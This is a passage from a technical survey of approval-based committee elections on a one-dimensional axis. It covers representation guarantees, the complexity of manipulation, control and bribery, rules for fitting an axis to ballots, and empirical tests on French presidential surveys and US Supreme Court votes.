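VI does help, because a voter's supporting group can always be a block of consecutive voters around her. Brill and colleagues use this in a two-pass algorithm. The first pass goes through the voters from left to right. For each voter, it adds candidates she approves until she has half the seats justified by the part of her group that starts with her and extends to the right, rounded down. The second pass goes from right to left and does the same for the part of her group to her left. Each pass uses at most half the seats.

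This guarantees that every voter's entitlement is at most twice her number of approved winners, plus 4. A voter entitled to 20 seats has at least 8 approved winners, and a voter entitled to 10 has at least 3, but a voter entitled to 4 may have none. No algorithm can do much better than the factor of 2. If one voter approves only the first three of six candidates, another approves only the last three, and everyone else approves all six, the first two voters are each entitled to three of the four seats, but at least one of them has at most two approved winners.

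Common rules do not provide this guarantee. In one VI profile with 28 voters and 14 seats, a voter is entitled to seven seats, but PAV, approval voting and the method of equal shares each elect only one candidate she approves.

The table shows the best guarantees that Brill and colleagues prove for each condition.

| Condition | Guarantee for a voter with w approved winners |
|---|---|
| Partition | Entitled to at most w |
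| CEI, VEI | Entitled to at most 2w |
| DUE, VI | Entitled to at most 2w + 4 |
| CI | None |

They also generated random profiles with 100 voters and 50 candidates. Almost all of the VI profiles had a committee that provides individual representation, while almost none of the CI profiles did unless the committee had more than 35 members. They attribute this partly to how they generated the CI profiles, in which almost a fifth of the voters approved at least a fifth of the candidates. Such voters belong to many groups with competing claims. The experiment therefore compares two ways of generating ballots, and CI profiles with shorter ballots might do better.

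Individual representation can also conflict with the core. Brill and colleagues give a profile with 12 voters and six seats in which some committees provide individual representation and some are in the core, but none does both. That profile satisfies neither CI nor VI.

Two weaker standards apply to any group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same candidate. *Semi-strong justified representation* (SSJR) requires every member of the group to approve at least one winner. *Strong justified representation* (SJR) requires at least one winner whom all members approve.

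Neither is always possible on CI or VI profiles. Suppose six voters fill three seats and approve {a}, {a,b}, {b}, {c}, {c,d} and {d}. Each candidate has two supporters, enough for a group to count, so all six voters need an approved winner. That requires electing all four candidates. This profile satisfies DUE, so even a shared radius does not guarantee that either is possible.

SSJR is always possible on CEI and VEI profiles. With at least two seats on a CEI profile, we can elect the candidates at the two ends of the axis, and everyone who approves anybody approves one of them. On a VEI profile, each candidate's supporters form a block starting at the left or right end of the voter order. We elect the candidate with the largest block from each end. Every other candidate's supporters lie within one of these two blocks, so any group that approves a common candidate also approves a common winner.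 VEI profiles therefore always allow SJR as well as SSJR.

*Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* shows that SJR is not always possible on CEI profiles. For example, suppose four voters fill two seats and approve {a}, {a,b}, {b,c} and {c}. Each candidate has two supporters who approve no other candidate in common, so SJR would require electing all three.

When a committee cannot meet these standards in full, we can look for one that meets them for as many candidates' supporter groups as possible. This is NP-hard for arbitrary ballots. For SJR, a greedy algorithm reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible number, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. For SSJR, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage. On CI and VI profiles, polynomial-time algorithms find the best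 committee for either standard. If a profile would satisfy CI after the removal of a few known candidates, an algorithm can maximise SJR exactly, with a running time that grows steeply only with the number of those candidates.

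## Manipulation, control and bribery

The fairness guarantees for committees take the ballots as given, but people may try to influence them. In *manipulation*, a voter misstates her preferences. In *control*, an organiser adds or removes voters or candidates. In *bribery*, someone pays voters to change their ballots. An axis affects each of these differently.

### When an insincere ballot can help

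In a single-winner approval election, a voter with dichotomous preferences never gains by voting insincerely. Suppose w wins when she votes sincerely. If she finds w acceptable, she already has the best possible result. If not, every candidate she likes lost to w even with her approval. An insincere ballot cannot give any of them more approvals or take one away from w, whom she did not approve. At most, she can replace w with another candidate she dislikes. The argument needs only a fixed tie-breaking order, not an axis, so it also covers the triangle profile.

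The same reasoning applies when the k candidates with the most approvals form a committee. A voter can't increase the number of winners she likes by dropping a candidate she likes from her ballot or adding one she dislikes.

This protection disappears when voters have finer preferences. In the earlier example with the ballots {a,b}, {a,b} and {b,c}, b wins although the first two voters prefer a. If one of them approves only a, a and b tie with two approvals each, and an alphabetical tie-break elects a. The new ballots still fit the axis a b c, so requiring ballots to fit an axis does not prevent this manipulation. In practice, voters may not find such opportunities. Lackner and Skowron describe experiments in which voters with finer preferences used various rules of thumb, some of which worked against them.

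### Proportional committees and honest ballots

Under PAV, a voter can gain by leaving out candidates she likes but expects to win without her. Suppose three voters approve {a,b,c}, two approve {a,b,d}, and there are three seats. PAV elects {a,b,c}, with a score of 8.5 against 8.17 for {a,b,d}. If one of the two voters who like d approves only d, the scores become 7 and 7.33, and PAV elects {a,b,d}. She now has three winners she likes instead of two, because omitting a and b made her appear poorly represented. Every ballot, including the insincere one, is an interval of the axis c a b d that includes one of its ends, so even CEI does not prevent this.

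The problem is not specific to PAV. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves that no rule that always chooses a single committee can meet three modest requirements when there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by the number of seats:

- *Proportionality:* on a partition profile, if at least n/k voters approve only c, then c wins a seat.
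- *Strategyproofness:* no voter can leave out some of the candidates she likes and thereby keep all her approved winners and gain another.
- *Weak efficiency:* a candidate with no approvals does not win if at least k candidates have some.

The original 2018 version of the theorem did not include weak efficiency. Peters added it after three readers found a gap in the proof.

A computer search found the core of the proof, which a person can check by hand. This core uses three voters, three seats and four candidates, so a single voter who approves only one candidate is already a large enough group.

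| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a,b} | {c} | {d} | {a,c,d} |
| {a,b} | {a,c} | {d} | {a,c,d} |
| {b} | {a,c} | {d} | {b,c,d} |

In the first row, c and d must win. The third winner is a or b, and we can call that candidate a.

In the second row, voter 2 could leave out a, which would produce the first row and elect both a and c. The committee must therefore already contain both. It must also contain d. If voters 1 and 2 had both approved {a,b,c}, proportionality would have required electing d. They must not be able to remove d by shortening their ballots, since that would elect all three of their candidates.

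In the third row, b and d must win. The last seat must go to c, because if a won it, voter 1 in the second row could have gained b by leaving a off the ballot.

Five more rounds of the same reasoning lead to the ballots {b}, {c} and {a,d}, with the committee {a,b,c}. If voter 1 also approves a, the committee must stay the same. But voter 3 can then leave a off her ballot, which restores the ballots in the first row and elects {a,c,d}. She keeps a and gains d, so the rule is not strategyproof.

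### Does the conflict survive on a line?

Every profile in this proof satisfies CI on some axis and VI in some voter order. The conflict therefore remains under either condition, at least in an election of this size, if changing a ballot may also change the axis or the order.

The answer may differ if the axis is fixed in advance, for example because everyone agrees where the candidates stand. The proof uses the ballots {a,c}, {c,d} and {a,d}, which form a triangle, so no single axis fits all its profiles. Peters repeated the computer search on CI profiles and found no sign of an impossibility for small elections. That search must have used a fixed axis, since the proof above would otherwise apply. Peters left open whether a general rule exists, and no later work appears to have settled it. PAV is not such a rule, because it is manipulable on a fixed axis, as the first example shows.

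There appears to be no published answer for VI with a fixed order of voters either. The proof does not carry over directly. In its last profile, voters 1 and 3 approve a but voter 2 does not, which violates VI for the order 1, 2, 3.

Lackner and Skowron report a theorem by Sirin Botan about partition profiles. When voters' true preferences form such a profile, no voter can gain under any Thiele rule by reporting a subset of her true ballot, a superset of it, or a set that shares no candidates with it. If each voter must choose one whole party list, her only insincere ballots are other parties' lists, which share no candidates with her own, so PAV is both proportional and safe from manipulation.

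When voters may approve several parties, proportional representation and strategyproofness are again incompatible for every rule that treats voters alike, as Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*. They also consider a weaker requirement, which protects only against manipulation by voters who approve none of the elected parties. They find that most of the common rules fail even this, and that Chamberlin-Courant is the only Thiele rule that satisfies it.

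### Adding and removing voters

Faliszewski and colleagues give examples of control, such as sending vans to take supporters without cars to the polls, or spreading a rumour that police will arrest voters with outstanding warrants. They consider ten versions of the control problem for single-winner approval voting, eight of which are either impossible or easy. For example, adding candidates cannot help a losing candidate, because it does not change anyone's approvals.

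*Constructive control by adding voters* and *constructive control by deleting voters* are both NP-hard for arbitrary ballots. In the first, the organiser wants to make candidate p win by adding up to a given number of voters from a pool whose ballots she knows. In the second, she removes up to a given number of voters instead. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that both problems can be solved in polynomial time when the ballots are intervals of an axis.

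When adding voters, the organiser only considers those who approve p. Each of them approves an unbroken block that includes p, so anyone who approves a distant candidate also approves everyone in between. The organiser therefore only has to watch certain *dangerous rivals*. To the right of p, the first is the nearest candidate with at least as many approvals as p, the next is the nearest candidate beyond it with more approvals than the first, and so on. Those to the left are defined the same way.

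The algorithm starts with the nearest dangerous rival to the right of p. Only ballots that end before this rival help p catch up, and the algorithm picks those that extend least far to the left because they give the fewest approvals to rivals on that side. It adds just enough of them for p to overtake the rival, repeats this for each remaining dangerous rival on the right, and then does the same on the left.

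Suppose the axis is a b p c, the pool contains {b,p}, {a,b,p}, {a,b,p} and {p,c}, and the organiser may add three voters.

| | a | b | p | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals at the start | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| After adding {b,p} | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After adding {a,b,p} | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After adding {p,c} | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The first two additions put p ahead of c, and the third puts p ahead of a. Adding both {a,b,p} voters first would also have put p ahead of c, but a would then have had five approvals, and p could only have tied with a.

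Deleting voters works similarly. The organiser removes only voters who reject p, starting on each side with those whose ballots extend furthest from p.

### Paying for changed ballots

Studies of bribery usually assume that the briber knows every ballot and wants to get a candidate p onto the committee as cheaply as possible. Faliszewski, Skowron and Talmon (2021), in *Bribery as a Measure of Candidate Success*, suggest using this cost to measure how well a losing candidate did, since a candidate who needed only a few more approvals came close to winning.

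Kusek, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *Bribery Can Get Harder in Structured Multiwinner Approval Election*, study bribery in elections where the k candidates with the most approvals form the committee. They require the ballots to satisfy CI or VI on a known order both before and after the bribery. In one example, a hotel wants to hire extra staff on its k busiest days. The days are the candidates and the bookings are the ballots. A guest may extend, shorten or move a stay, but the days of the stay must remain consecutive.

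The table gives some of their results alongside earlier ones for arbitrary ballots. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time, and "hard" means NP-complete.

| What the briber pays for | Arbitrary ballots | CI | VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding approvals | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Deleting approvals, each with its own price | Easy | Hard | Easy |
| Moving approvals to p, each with its own price | Hard | Easy | Easy |
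| Moving approvals between any candidates, all at the same price | Easy | Hard | Open |

Bribery by deleting approvals can be harder when ballots must be intervals of the axis. With arbitrary ballots, the briber can treat each rival separately. He works out the cheapest way to bring each stronger rival down to p's total, then pays for the cheapest rivals until fewer than k remain ahead of p. Under CI, removing a candidate from the middle of a ballot leaves a gap, so the briber must also remove everyone on one side of her, and each purchase can affect several rivals. The hardness proof uses approvals whose deletion is free, costs one unit or cannot be bought. The case of equal prices is open.

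Moving approvals is NP-hard under CI even when every move costs the same. The proof reduces from the NP-hard problem of choosing h nodes, no two of them linked, in a network where every node has three links. Each node becomes a candidate, and each link becomes a voter who approves the candidates for its two nodes and everyone between them, including many popular extra candidates.

Candidate p starts three approvals behind every town and gets a seat only if h towns lose three approvals each. The briber's budget allows 3h moves. A road voter can move her approval from the town at one end of her ballot to the candidate just beyond the other end. She cannot abandon both towns without moving her whole ballot past the extra candidates, which would exceed the budget. The briber therefore succeeds only by choosing h towns with no road between any two of them.

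Faliszewski and colleagues had already shown that requiring ballots to fit an axis can make cheating harder, but only with a deliberately artificial rule. Under that rule, everyone wins if the ballots fit no axis, so three manipulators can always succeed by casting the ballots of the triangle profile, unless ballots must fit an axis. Faliszewski's group conjectured that no natural voting system would behave this way. The results of Kusek and colleagues are for bribery rather than the manipulation and control that Faliszewski's group studied, but they apply to a voting rule that many organisations use.

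### What hardness means for a real election

The new hardness results do little to protect real elections, because they require the briber to keep every ballot an interval of the axis. That restriction makes sense for hotel bookings, but a bribed voter can approve any candidates. A briber who can buy any ballots can use the fast methods for arbitrary ballots, because a CI profile is a special case of an arbitrary profile.

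NP-hardness is weak protection even when ballots do not fit on a line, because it describes only the hardest cases, and a particular election may be easy to rig. Faliszewski and colleagues point to research on approximation algorithms and on heuristics that usually work. An organiser who brings in extra voters can also succeed with a few more than the minimum.

A fast algorithm does not make rigging an election easy in practice, because the algorithms for control and bribery require every relevant ballot in advance. With a secret ballot, an organiser has only polls and guesses. This is less of a problem when measuring how close a losing candidate came to winning, because the ballots are already available.

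A few voters who do not fit the axis would not offer much protection either. The algorithm for adding voters uses only the approval totals of those already registered, so only the ballots in the pool of voters who could be added have to fit an axis. If ten ballots in the pool do not fit, the organiser can try each of the 1,024 ways of including or excluding them and run the algorithm on the rest. Each additional misfit doubles the work, so this becomes impractical when there are many.

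## How close real ballots come to an axis

In an election with thousands of voters, somebody almost always approves candidates on both sides of one they don't approve, whatever the axis, so the exact test for consecutive ones only confirms that no axis fits. It is more useful to know which axis comes closest and how many ballots fit it. Polling firms need such an order when they present French presidential candidates from left to right. Archaeologists use the same idea to date objects, because a style that was in fashion for one period should appear on an unbroken run of objects when they are arranged by age.

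Delemazure, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Ways of Obtaining Candidate Orderings from Approval Ballots*, study five rules for choosing an axis. Each rule gives every ballot a penalty on every axis, which is zero if the approved candidates are next to each other and positive otherwise. The rule picks the axis with the lowest total penalty, or several axes if they tie.

### Five ways to count misfits

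The rules differ in how they treat a gap, meaning one or more rejected candidates with approved candidates on both sides.

- *Voter Deletion* counts the ballots that have a gap, however large it is.
- *Minimum Flips* counts the fewest approvals that we must add or remove to close the gaps.
- *Ballot Completion* only allows additions, so it counts the rejected candidates inside the gaps.
- *Minimum Swaps* leaves the ballot alone and counts how many times neighbours on the axis must change places before the approved candidates stand together. Each rejected candidate in a gap has to move past all the approved candidates on one side, and the rule uses the side with fewer.
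- *Forbidden Triples* counts every set of three candidates in which the voter approves the outer two and rejects the middle one.

On the axis a b c d, the ballot {a,d} has a penalty of 1 under Voter Deletion and under Minimum Flips, which can remove a. The penalty is 2 under Ballot Completion, which adds b and c; under Minimum Swaps, which needs two swaps to bring a next to d; and under Forbidden Triples, which counts a b d and a c d. The rules differ more on ballots with more approved candidates on each side of the gap.

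| Ballot | Axis | Voter Deletion | Minimum Flips | Ballot Completion | Minimum Swaps | Forbidden Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a,d} | a b c d | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| {a,b,d,e} | a b c d e | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| {a,b,g,h} | a b c d e f g h | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

For any ballot and axis, the cost never falls from left to right in this table. With three candidates, all five rules agree. With four, Voter Deletion always agrees with Minimum Flips, and Ballot Completion always agrees with Minimum Swaps, but the choice of rule can still affect the result. For example, suppose that of 13 voters, four approve {b,c,d}, four approve {a,b}, three approve {a,d}, one approves {a,c} and one approves {b,c}.

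| Axis | Voter Deletion | Ballot Completion | Forbidden Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c d | **4** | 7 | 7 |
| d a b c | 5 | **5** | 9 |
| a d b c | 5 | 6 | **6** |
| a b d c | 5 | 6 | **6** |

All the rules put b between a and c, but they disagree about where d belongs.

Choosing a rule for scoring axes amounts to guessing how the gaps in ballots arose. If a true axis exists and voters make independent errors, the most probable axis minimises the sum over all ballots of −log(probability of the ballot, given the axis). Voter Deletion is correct if most voters approve a random block of neighbouring candidates and a few approve candidates at random. Ballot Completion suits voters who leave out candidates they have never heard of. Earlier researchers used it on French ballots from 2012 and 2017.

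Finding the best axis is NP-hard under all five rules, even if nobody approves more than two candidates. To see why for Voter Deletion, suppose every ballot names two candidates and no two ballots are the same. We can represent each candidate as a dot and each ballot as a line joining its two candidates. An axis with m candidates has m − 1 neighbouring pairs, so it fits at most m − 1 ballots. It fits that many exactly when it follows the lines and visits every dot once. Deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. For up to 12 candidates, the program used by Delemazure and colleagues never took more than an hour, because it discards whole groups of axes at once.

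### Clones and other tests

One way to choose among the rules is to ask which reasonable properties each one has.

| Property | Rules that have it |
|---|---|
| One extra ballot never replaces all the chosen axes | Voter Deletion |
| A chosen axis remains chosen when a voter fills the gaps that her ballot has on it | Voter Deletion, Ballot Completion |
| A candidate with no approvals never stands in a gap | Ballot Completion, Minimum Swaps, Forbidden Triples |
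| If every voter rejects exactly one candidate, the most approved candidate stands in the middle | Minimum Swaps, Forbidden Triples |
| Candidates with identical supporters stand together | Forbidden Triples |
| Adding or removing such a duplicate does not change the order of the others | Voter Deletion |

Minimum Flips has none of these properties. A small example shows how it violates the second. Suppose there are six candidates and 15 voters, who cast each possible ballot of four names once. Every axis then needs the same number of flips, so a b f c d e is among those chosen. The voter who approves {a,b,e,f} now adds c and d, which fills her gap on that axis. Her new ballot fits every axis without flips, whereas her old one needed one flip on a b f c d e and two on a b c d e f. The second axis now has a lower total, so a b f c d e is no longer chosen.

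Two candidates are *clones* if exactly the same voters approve them. Perfect clones are rare, but candidates from the same wing of politics can come close. A rule may mishandle clones by separating them on the axis. Suppose two voters approve {b,c}, two approve {c,d} and one approves {a,a′,b,d}, where a and a′ are clones. Voter Deletion returns several axes that each break one ballot, including a b c d a′, which puts the clones at opposite ends.

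Adding a clone can also change the order of the existing candidates. Suppose three voters approve {a,b}, four approve {a,c} and two approve {b,c}. Ballot Completion chooses the order b a c, which requires adding 2 names to the ballots. If a′, a clone approved by exactly the same voters as a, joins the election, b a a′ c requires adding 4 names, because each {b,c} ballot is now missing two. The order b c a a′ requires only 3, so the rule chooses it, and c moves to the other side of a.

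Delemazure's group proved that no rule avoids both problems if it adds up a penalty for each ballot, treats the candidates alike and, whenever some axis fits perfectly, returns exactly the axes that fit. The proof starts with many ballots {b,c}, equally many {c,d} and a single ballot {a,b,d}.

1. The best axes are a b c d and b c d a. All others break one of the large groups. On these two, the single ballot gives the rows 1101 and 1011, which are mirror images and so cost the same.
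2. Add a clone of b. If clones stand together and do not disturb the other candidates, a b b′ c d and b b′ c d a must both be best. The single ballot now gives the rows 11101 and 11011, so these two rows cost the same.
3. Add a clone of a to the original ballots instead. The axis a a′ b c d is now best, with the row 11101. But a b c d a′ gives the row 11011, which costs the same, so it is best too, and it separates the clones.

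A rule can avoid this problem by merging clones into one candidate, choosing an axis, and then separating the clones again, but it no longer adds up a separate penalty for each ballot.

Delemazure and colleagues prove that, with six or more candidates, only Voter Deletion remains if we require that clones not disturb the other candidates and that a voter who fills the gaps in her own ballot not hurt an axis. The gap condition forces a ballot's cost to depend only on how many candidates the voter approves and how many stand in her gaps. The clone condition then makes the cost depend only on the sum of these two numbers, and finally makes it the same for every ballot with a gap. Both conditions are necessary. A rule that counts separate gaps, whatever their length, satisfies the clone condition but violates the gap condition, and Ballot Completion violates the clone condition.

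Whatever rule we use to choose an axis, removing a candidate who is not a clone can change the order of the others. Suppose three voters approve {a,b}, {a,c} and {a,d}. On any axis, at least two of b, c and d are on the same side of a. If we delete the third, the ballots fit on a line only with a between the remaining two, so the order must change.

### Recovering a true axis

To test whether the rules recover a true axis, Delemazure and colleagues simulated elections with 100 voters and seven candidates on a line. Each voter perceives each candidate's position with a random error, approves the candidates who seem to lie within a fixed radius, and ranks all seven by apparent distance. Without the errors, the ballots would satisfy DUE. They ran 1,000 elections for each combination of four error sizes and five radii. They scored each chosen axis by its *Kendall-tau distance*, the fewest swaps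 between neighbours that turn it into the true axis or its mirror image.

The simulation also tested two methods that use the rankings. One is the ranking version of Voter Deletion, which looks for the axis on which the most rankings are single-peaked. The other is the ranking version of Forbidden Triples.

For most combinations, all five approval rules came closer to the true axis than either ranking method did. Forbidden Triples on rankings did better when the radius was very small or very large, because many voters then approved nobody, one candidate or everybody, and such ballots contain no information about the axis. It also did slightly better when the errors were small, but the approval rules were then less than one swap away on average. Voter Deletion on rankings was seven or eight swaps from the true axis. A random order of seven candidates would be 7.8 swaps away on average, so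 this method recovered almost nothing.

Delemazure's group find it surprising that approvals can beat rankings, which contain more information. The simulation is better evidence about the two ranking methods than about rankings themselves, because anyone with the rankings could cut each one off after the first few places and apply an approval rule to the result. A full ranking includes comparisons between distant candidates on opposite sides of the voter, which small errors easily reverse, while an approval ballot records only who seemed close. The simulated voters also share one radius, which real voters need not.

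No rule did well under every kind of error. Four further simulations started from ballots that fit an axis and then added mavericks, flipped random approvals, dropped random approvals, or gave each voter a slightly shuffled axis. Voter Deletion did particularly badly except with mavericks, the one case for which it is the correct rule. All the rules tended to push unpopular candidates to the ends of the axis. This usually makes sense, because a candidate at the end cannot fall between two candidates a voter approves, but it misplaces a centrist whom few voters know.

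### French presidential candidates

During the French presidential elections of 2017 and 2022, researchers ran an online survey called *Voter Autrement* ("voting differently"), in which people tried out other kinds of ballots. After cleaning, the 2017 data contain 20,076 approval ballots over 11 candidates and 5,796 complete rankings. The 2022 data contain 1,379 approval ballots over 12 candidates and 412 complete rankings. Anyone could take part, and the participants leaned heavily to the left, so Delemazure's group weighted them to match the official results.

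For 2017, Forbidden Triples put the candidates in the order Arthaud, Poutou, Hamon, Mélenchon, Macron, Lassalle, Fillon, Dupont-Aignan, Le Pen, Asselineau, Cheminade. The polling firm Ipsos used the same order, except that it swapped Hamon with Mélenchon and Asselineau with Cheminade. Polling firms' orders also differ from one another, so the table gives each method's average distance from them.

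| Method | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Deletion | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Minimum Flips | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Ballot Completion | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Minimum Swaps | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Forbidden Triples | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| Voter Deletion, rankings | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Forbidden Triples, rankings | 5.7 | 3.9 |

In 2017, any two of the seven polling firms' orders differed by 4.5 swaps on average. Four of the approval rules were therefore as close to the firms as the firms were to each other. A random order of 11 candidates would be about 22 swaps away, so Voter Deletion on rankings again did no better than chance. In 2022, however, Forbidden Triples came closer to the polling firms with rankings than any rule did with approvals.

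Most of the disagreement is over minor candidates. Five of the seven firms put Jean Lassalle between Macron and Fillon, and two put him at the far right end. The Forbidden Triples axis also has him between Macron and Fillon. The Voter Deletion axis has him at the far left end, beyond the Trotskyist Nathalie Arthaud, probably because so few voters approved him that his position hardly affects the number of broken ballots.

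### Is 60 per cent a lot?

The best axis under Voter Deletion fits more than 60 per cent of the approval ballots, while the best axis for the rankings fits less than 4 per cent of the rankings. Delemazure and colleagues cite a similar result for the 2002 Irish general election, where the best axis fitted between 0.4 and 2.9 per cent of the rankings.

These percentages are not comparable, because a full ranking is much harder to fit. Of the 39.9 million possible rankings of 11 candidates, only 1,024, or about one in 39,000, are single-peaked on a given axis. If 3 per cent of the rankings fit, that is more than a thousand times the rate we would expect from random rankings.

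Approval ballots are much easier to fit. A ballot with one name always fits. With 11 candidates on an axis fixed in advance, 10 of the 55 possible pairs are neighbours, so a random ballot with two names fits 18 per cent of the time. A random ballot with three names fits 5.5 per cent of the time (9 of 165). The 60 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many names people marked.

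*Dichotomous Preferences* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) reports ballot sizes for two French surveys, an in-person experiment with 1,069 voters in Grenoble in 2017 and the 2022 online survey.

| Names marked | Grenoble 2017 | Online 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| Two | 38.0% | 22.9% |
| Three or more | 42.6% | 66.2% |

If voters had chosen names at random but marked as many as voters in Grenoble did, about 27 per cent of the non-blank ballots would have fitted a fixed axis. With the 2022 ballot sizes, the figure is about 16 per cent. Choosing the best axis after seeing the ballots raises these figures by only about one point with 20,000 random ballots and about four points with 1,400. The share of real ballots that fit is far higher, at over 60 per cent.

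Ballots with fewer than two names fit any axis, so we can also leave them out. If 60 per cent of all ballots fit and the 2017 participants marked as many names as the Grenoble voters, about 51 per cent of the ballots with two or more names fit. For 2022, where the ballot sizes come from the same survey, the figure is about 56 per cent.

Random choice among all the candidates is too easy a benchmark, though, because voters concentrate on the well-known ones. If everyone chose at random among five leading candidates who were next to one another on the axis, 4 of the 10 possible pairs and 3 of the 10 possible triples would fit. With the Grenoble ballot sizes, and counting ballots with more than three names as having three, about 46 per cent of ballots would fit even though voters ignored left and right. A better test would shuffle the real ballots, keeping each candidate's total and each ballot's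 length, and then look for the best axis again. Until someone does this, we can say that French approval ballots clearly tend to follow an axis, but not how much of the 60 per cent is due to that tendency.

### Justices of the US Supreme Court

Votes on the US Supreme Court provide another test, because political scientists already have a standard ordering of the nine justices. The Martin-Quinn order comes from a statistical model of whether each justice sided with the majority. Delemazure's group instead treated each opinion, concurrence or dissent as a ballot approving the justices who joined it. They compared the results for 65 terms between 1946 and 2021, leaving out terms in which more than nine justices served.

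| Rule | Average distance from the Martin-Quinn order | Terms with the same median justice |
|---|---|---|
| Voter Deletion | 4.94 | 53.8% |
| Minimum Flips | 4.22 | 58.5% |
| Ballot Completion | 3.68 | 56.9% |
| Minimum Swaps | 3.55 | 64.6% |
| Forbidden Triples | 3.43 | 66.2% |

The largest possible distance is 18, and a random order would average about 14. A random order would put the same justice at the median, whose vote often decides a case, in only one term out of nine. All five rules therefore recover most of the Martin-Quinn order with much simpler calculations.

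Voter Deletion, the rule singled out by the theorem on clones, comes last on both measures, seemingly because it ignores how badly a ballot fails to form an interval. The difference in the median column is 43 terms against 35, so smaller gaps are weak evidence. The Martin-Quinn order is also an imperfect benchmark. Two justices may vote the same way for different reasons and sign different opinions, a difference that the ballots record but the Martin-Quinn model does not.

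### Do voters really see two groups?

Even a ballot that fits an axis may misrepresent the voter's preferences. Much of the theory assumes that preferences are dichotomous, meaning that voters have no favourites among the candidates they approve or among those they don't. Barbaro and Kurella tested this assumption with surveys in which people both rated and approved candidates. They used the two French surveys and one from Graz, Austria, in which 937 voters judged six parties in 2019.

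They consider the exact definition unlikely to hold in practice, so they tested three weaker ones. The first is that a voter approves everyone above some cut-off, which is what we assume when we derive ballots from rankings. The share of voters who rated every approved candidate strictly above every rejected one was 89 per cent in Grenoble, 67 per cent in Graz and 64 per cent in the 2022 French survey. Allowing ties between approved and rejected candidates raises these figures to 90, 86 and 81 per cent. (The paper's table swaps the two sets of figures, since a strict test cannot be easier to pass than a loose one.) So between 10 and 19 per cent of voters rejected somebody they rated higher than somebody they approved. The cut-off was usually high. About 90 per cent of the French voters placed it above their own median rating, which helps explain why many ballots are short.

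A voter who likes six candidates to six different degrees can pass the cut-off test, so passing it is little evidence of indifference. The second definition therefore requires a voter's ratings to vary less within the approved and rejected groups than between them. By the main measure, 68 per cent of voters met this definition in Grenoble, 51 per cent in Graz and 55 per cent in the 2022 survey. Among voters who approved at least three candidates, the share was about three quarters.

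These figures depend heavily on how one separates variation within groups from variation between them. Another standard method gives 85, 76 and 78 per cent, and a third gives 49, 6 and 35 per cent. The estimate for Graz thus ranges from 6 to 76 per cent with the same ratings. Barbaro and Kurella give reasons for preferring their measure, but the data alone clearly do not determine the share of voters whose preferences are roughly dichotomous.

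Under the third definition, a voter qualifies if their ratings fall most naturally into two clusters rather than three or more. This doesn't require ballots, so Barbaro and Kurella could apply it to 212,729 people in 172 elections in 54 countries. Two clusters fitted best for 57 per cent of people, three for about a quarter and four for 18 per cent. In the smaller surveys, where they also required the two clusters to be clearly separate, 47 per cent of voters qualified in Grenoble, 34 per cent in Graz and 32 per cent in the 2022 survey.

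They conclude that two groups are an acceptable approximation and better than any other fixed number. But for 30 to 40 per cent of voters, even the weaker definitions fail. This failure most affects results that assume a voter is equally happy with all her approved winners, such as those on manipulation and the core. It doesn't affect the algorithms that compute a committee, because they use only the ballots.

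### When a profile nearly fits

The algorithms for CI and VI profiles often still work when a few voters or candidates don't fit the axis, but they take more computing time. Delemazure's group cites two earlier papers on this, a 2017 paper by Neeldhara Misra and colleagues on the Chamberlin-Courant rule and a 2023 one by Jiehua Chen and colleagues that also covers Monroe's rule.

An algorithm can find the winners under the Chamberlin-Courant rule even when the ballots of t known voters don't fit the axis, as long as everyone else's do. It goes along the axis and chooses winners from left to right. At each step, it records the latest winner, the number of seats filled, which of the t misfits already approve a winner, and the best score so far among the other voters. It doesn't need to keep track of earlier winners, because one of these other voters has no approved winner only if her whole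 block of approved candidates lies between two successive winners or beyond the outermost ones. Tracking the misfits multiplies the work by at most 2^t, which is about 1,000 for ten misfits and about a million for 20.

Misfit candidates are easier to handle, and the method works for every Thiele rule. If deleting d known candidates leaves a CI profile, we try all 2^d choices of which ones to elect. For each choice, Peters's linear program fills the other seats, counting the winners each voter already approves. The ballots over the other candidates fit an axis, so the program has a whole-number optimum. With ten such candidates, this takes 1,024 linear programs.

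The September 2026 algorithm for SJR in *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* looks for winners that all supporters of a popular candidate share. It also needs to know in advance which candidates to delete, and finding the smallest such set is itself NP-hard. The algorithm does not cover SSJR, the weaker standard under which those supporters may have different winners.

Real ballots may allow committees that meet these standards even without an axis. The same work checked 16 profiles from French in-person experiments and 152 from the Supreme Court, for committees of two to seven members. Committees that meet SSJR existed much more often than committees that meet SJR, and both were more common in the French data. In the Supreme Court data, nearly every justice had enough support to count once the committee had three or more members, so there were many more groups to satisfy.

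Fairness guarantees weaken gradually as the number of misfit voters grows. Suppose we set aside t misfits and use the fast algorithm for LC profiles to find a committee in the core for the other voters. In the full election, a group may still have a valid objection to this committee, but only if it exceeds the required size by fewer than t voters. A larger group would still be big enough to object after we removed its misfits, which is impossible because the committee is in the core for the remaining voters. For example, if 100 voters elect ten members and three voters are misfits, a group needs ten voters to propose one candidate, but no group of 13 or more can have a valid objection with one candidate.

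The French surveys are far from this situation. The best axis may leave out as many as 8,000 ballots in 2017 and 550 in 2022, so a method whose running time doubles with each misfit voter is impractical. Deleting candidates is always manageable there, because any two candidates fit an axis and so at most nine of the 11 would have to go. But with 11 candidates there are at most 462 committees of any given size, so a computer can score them all. Methods for nearly fitting profiles are useful when there are many candidates and only a few voters or candidates spoil the axis, for instance when a city's residents vote on a hundred local projects.
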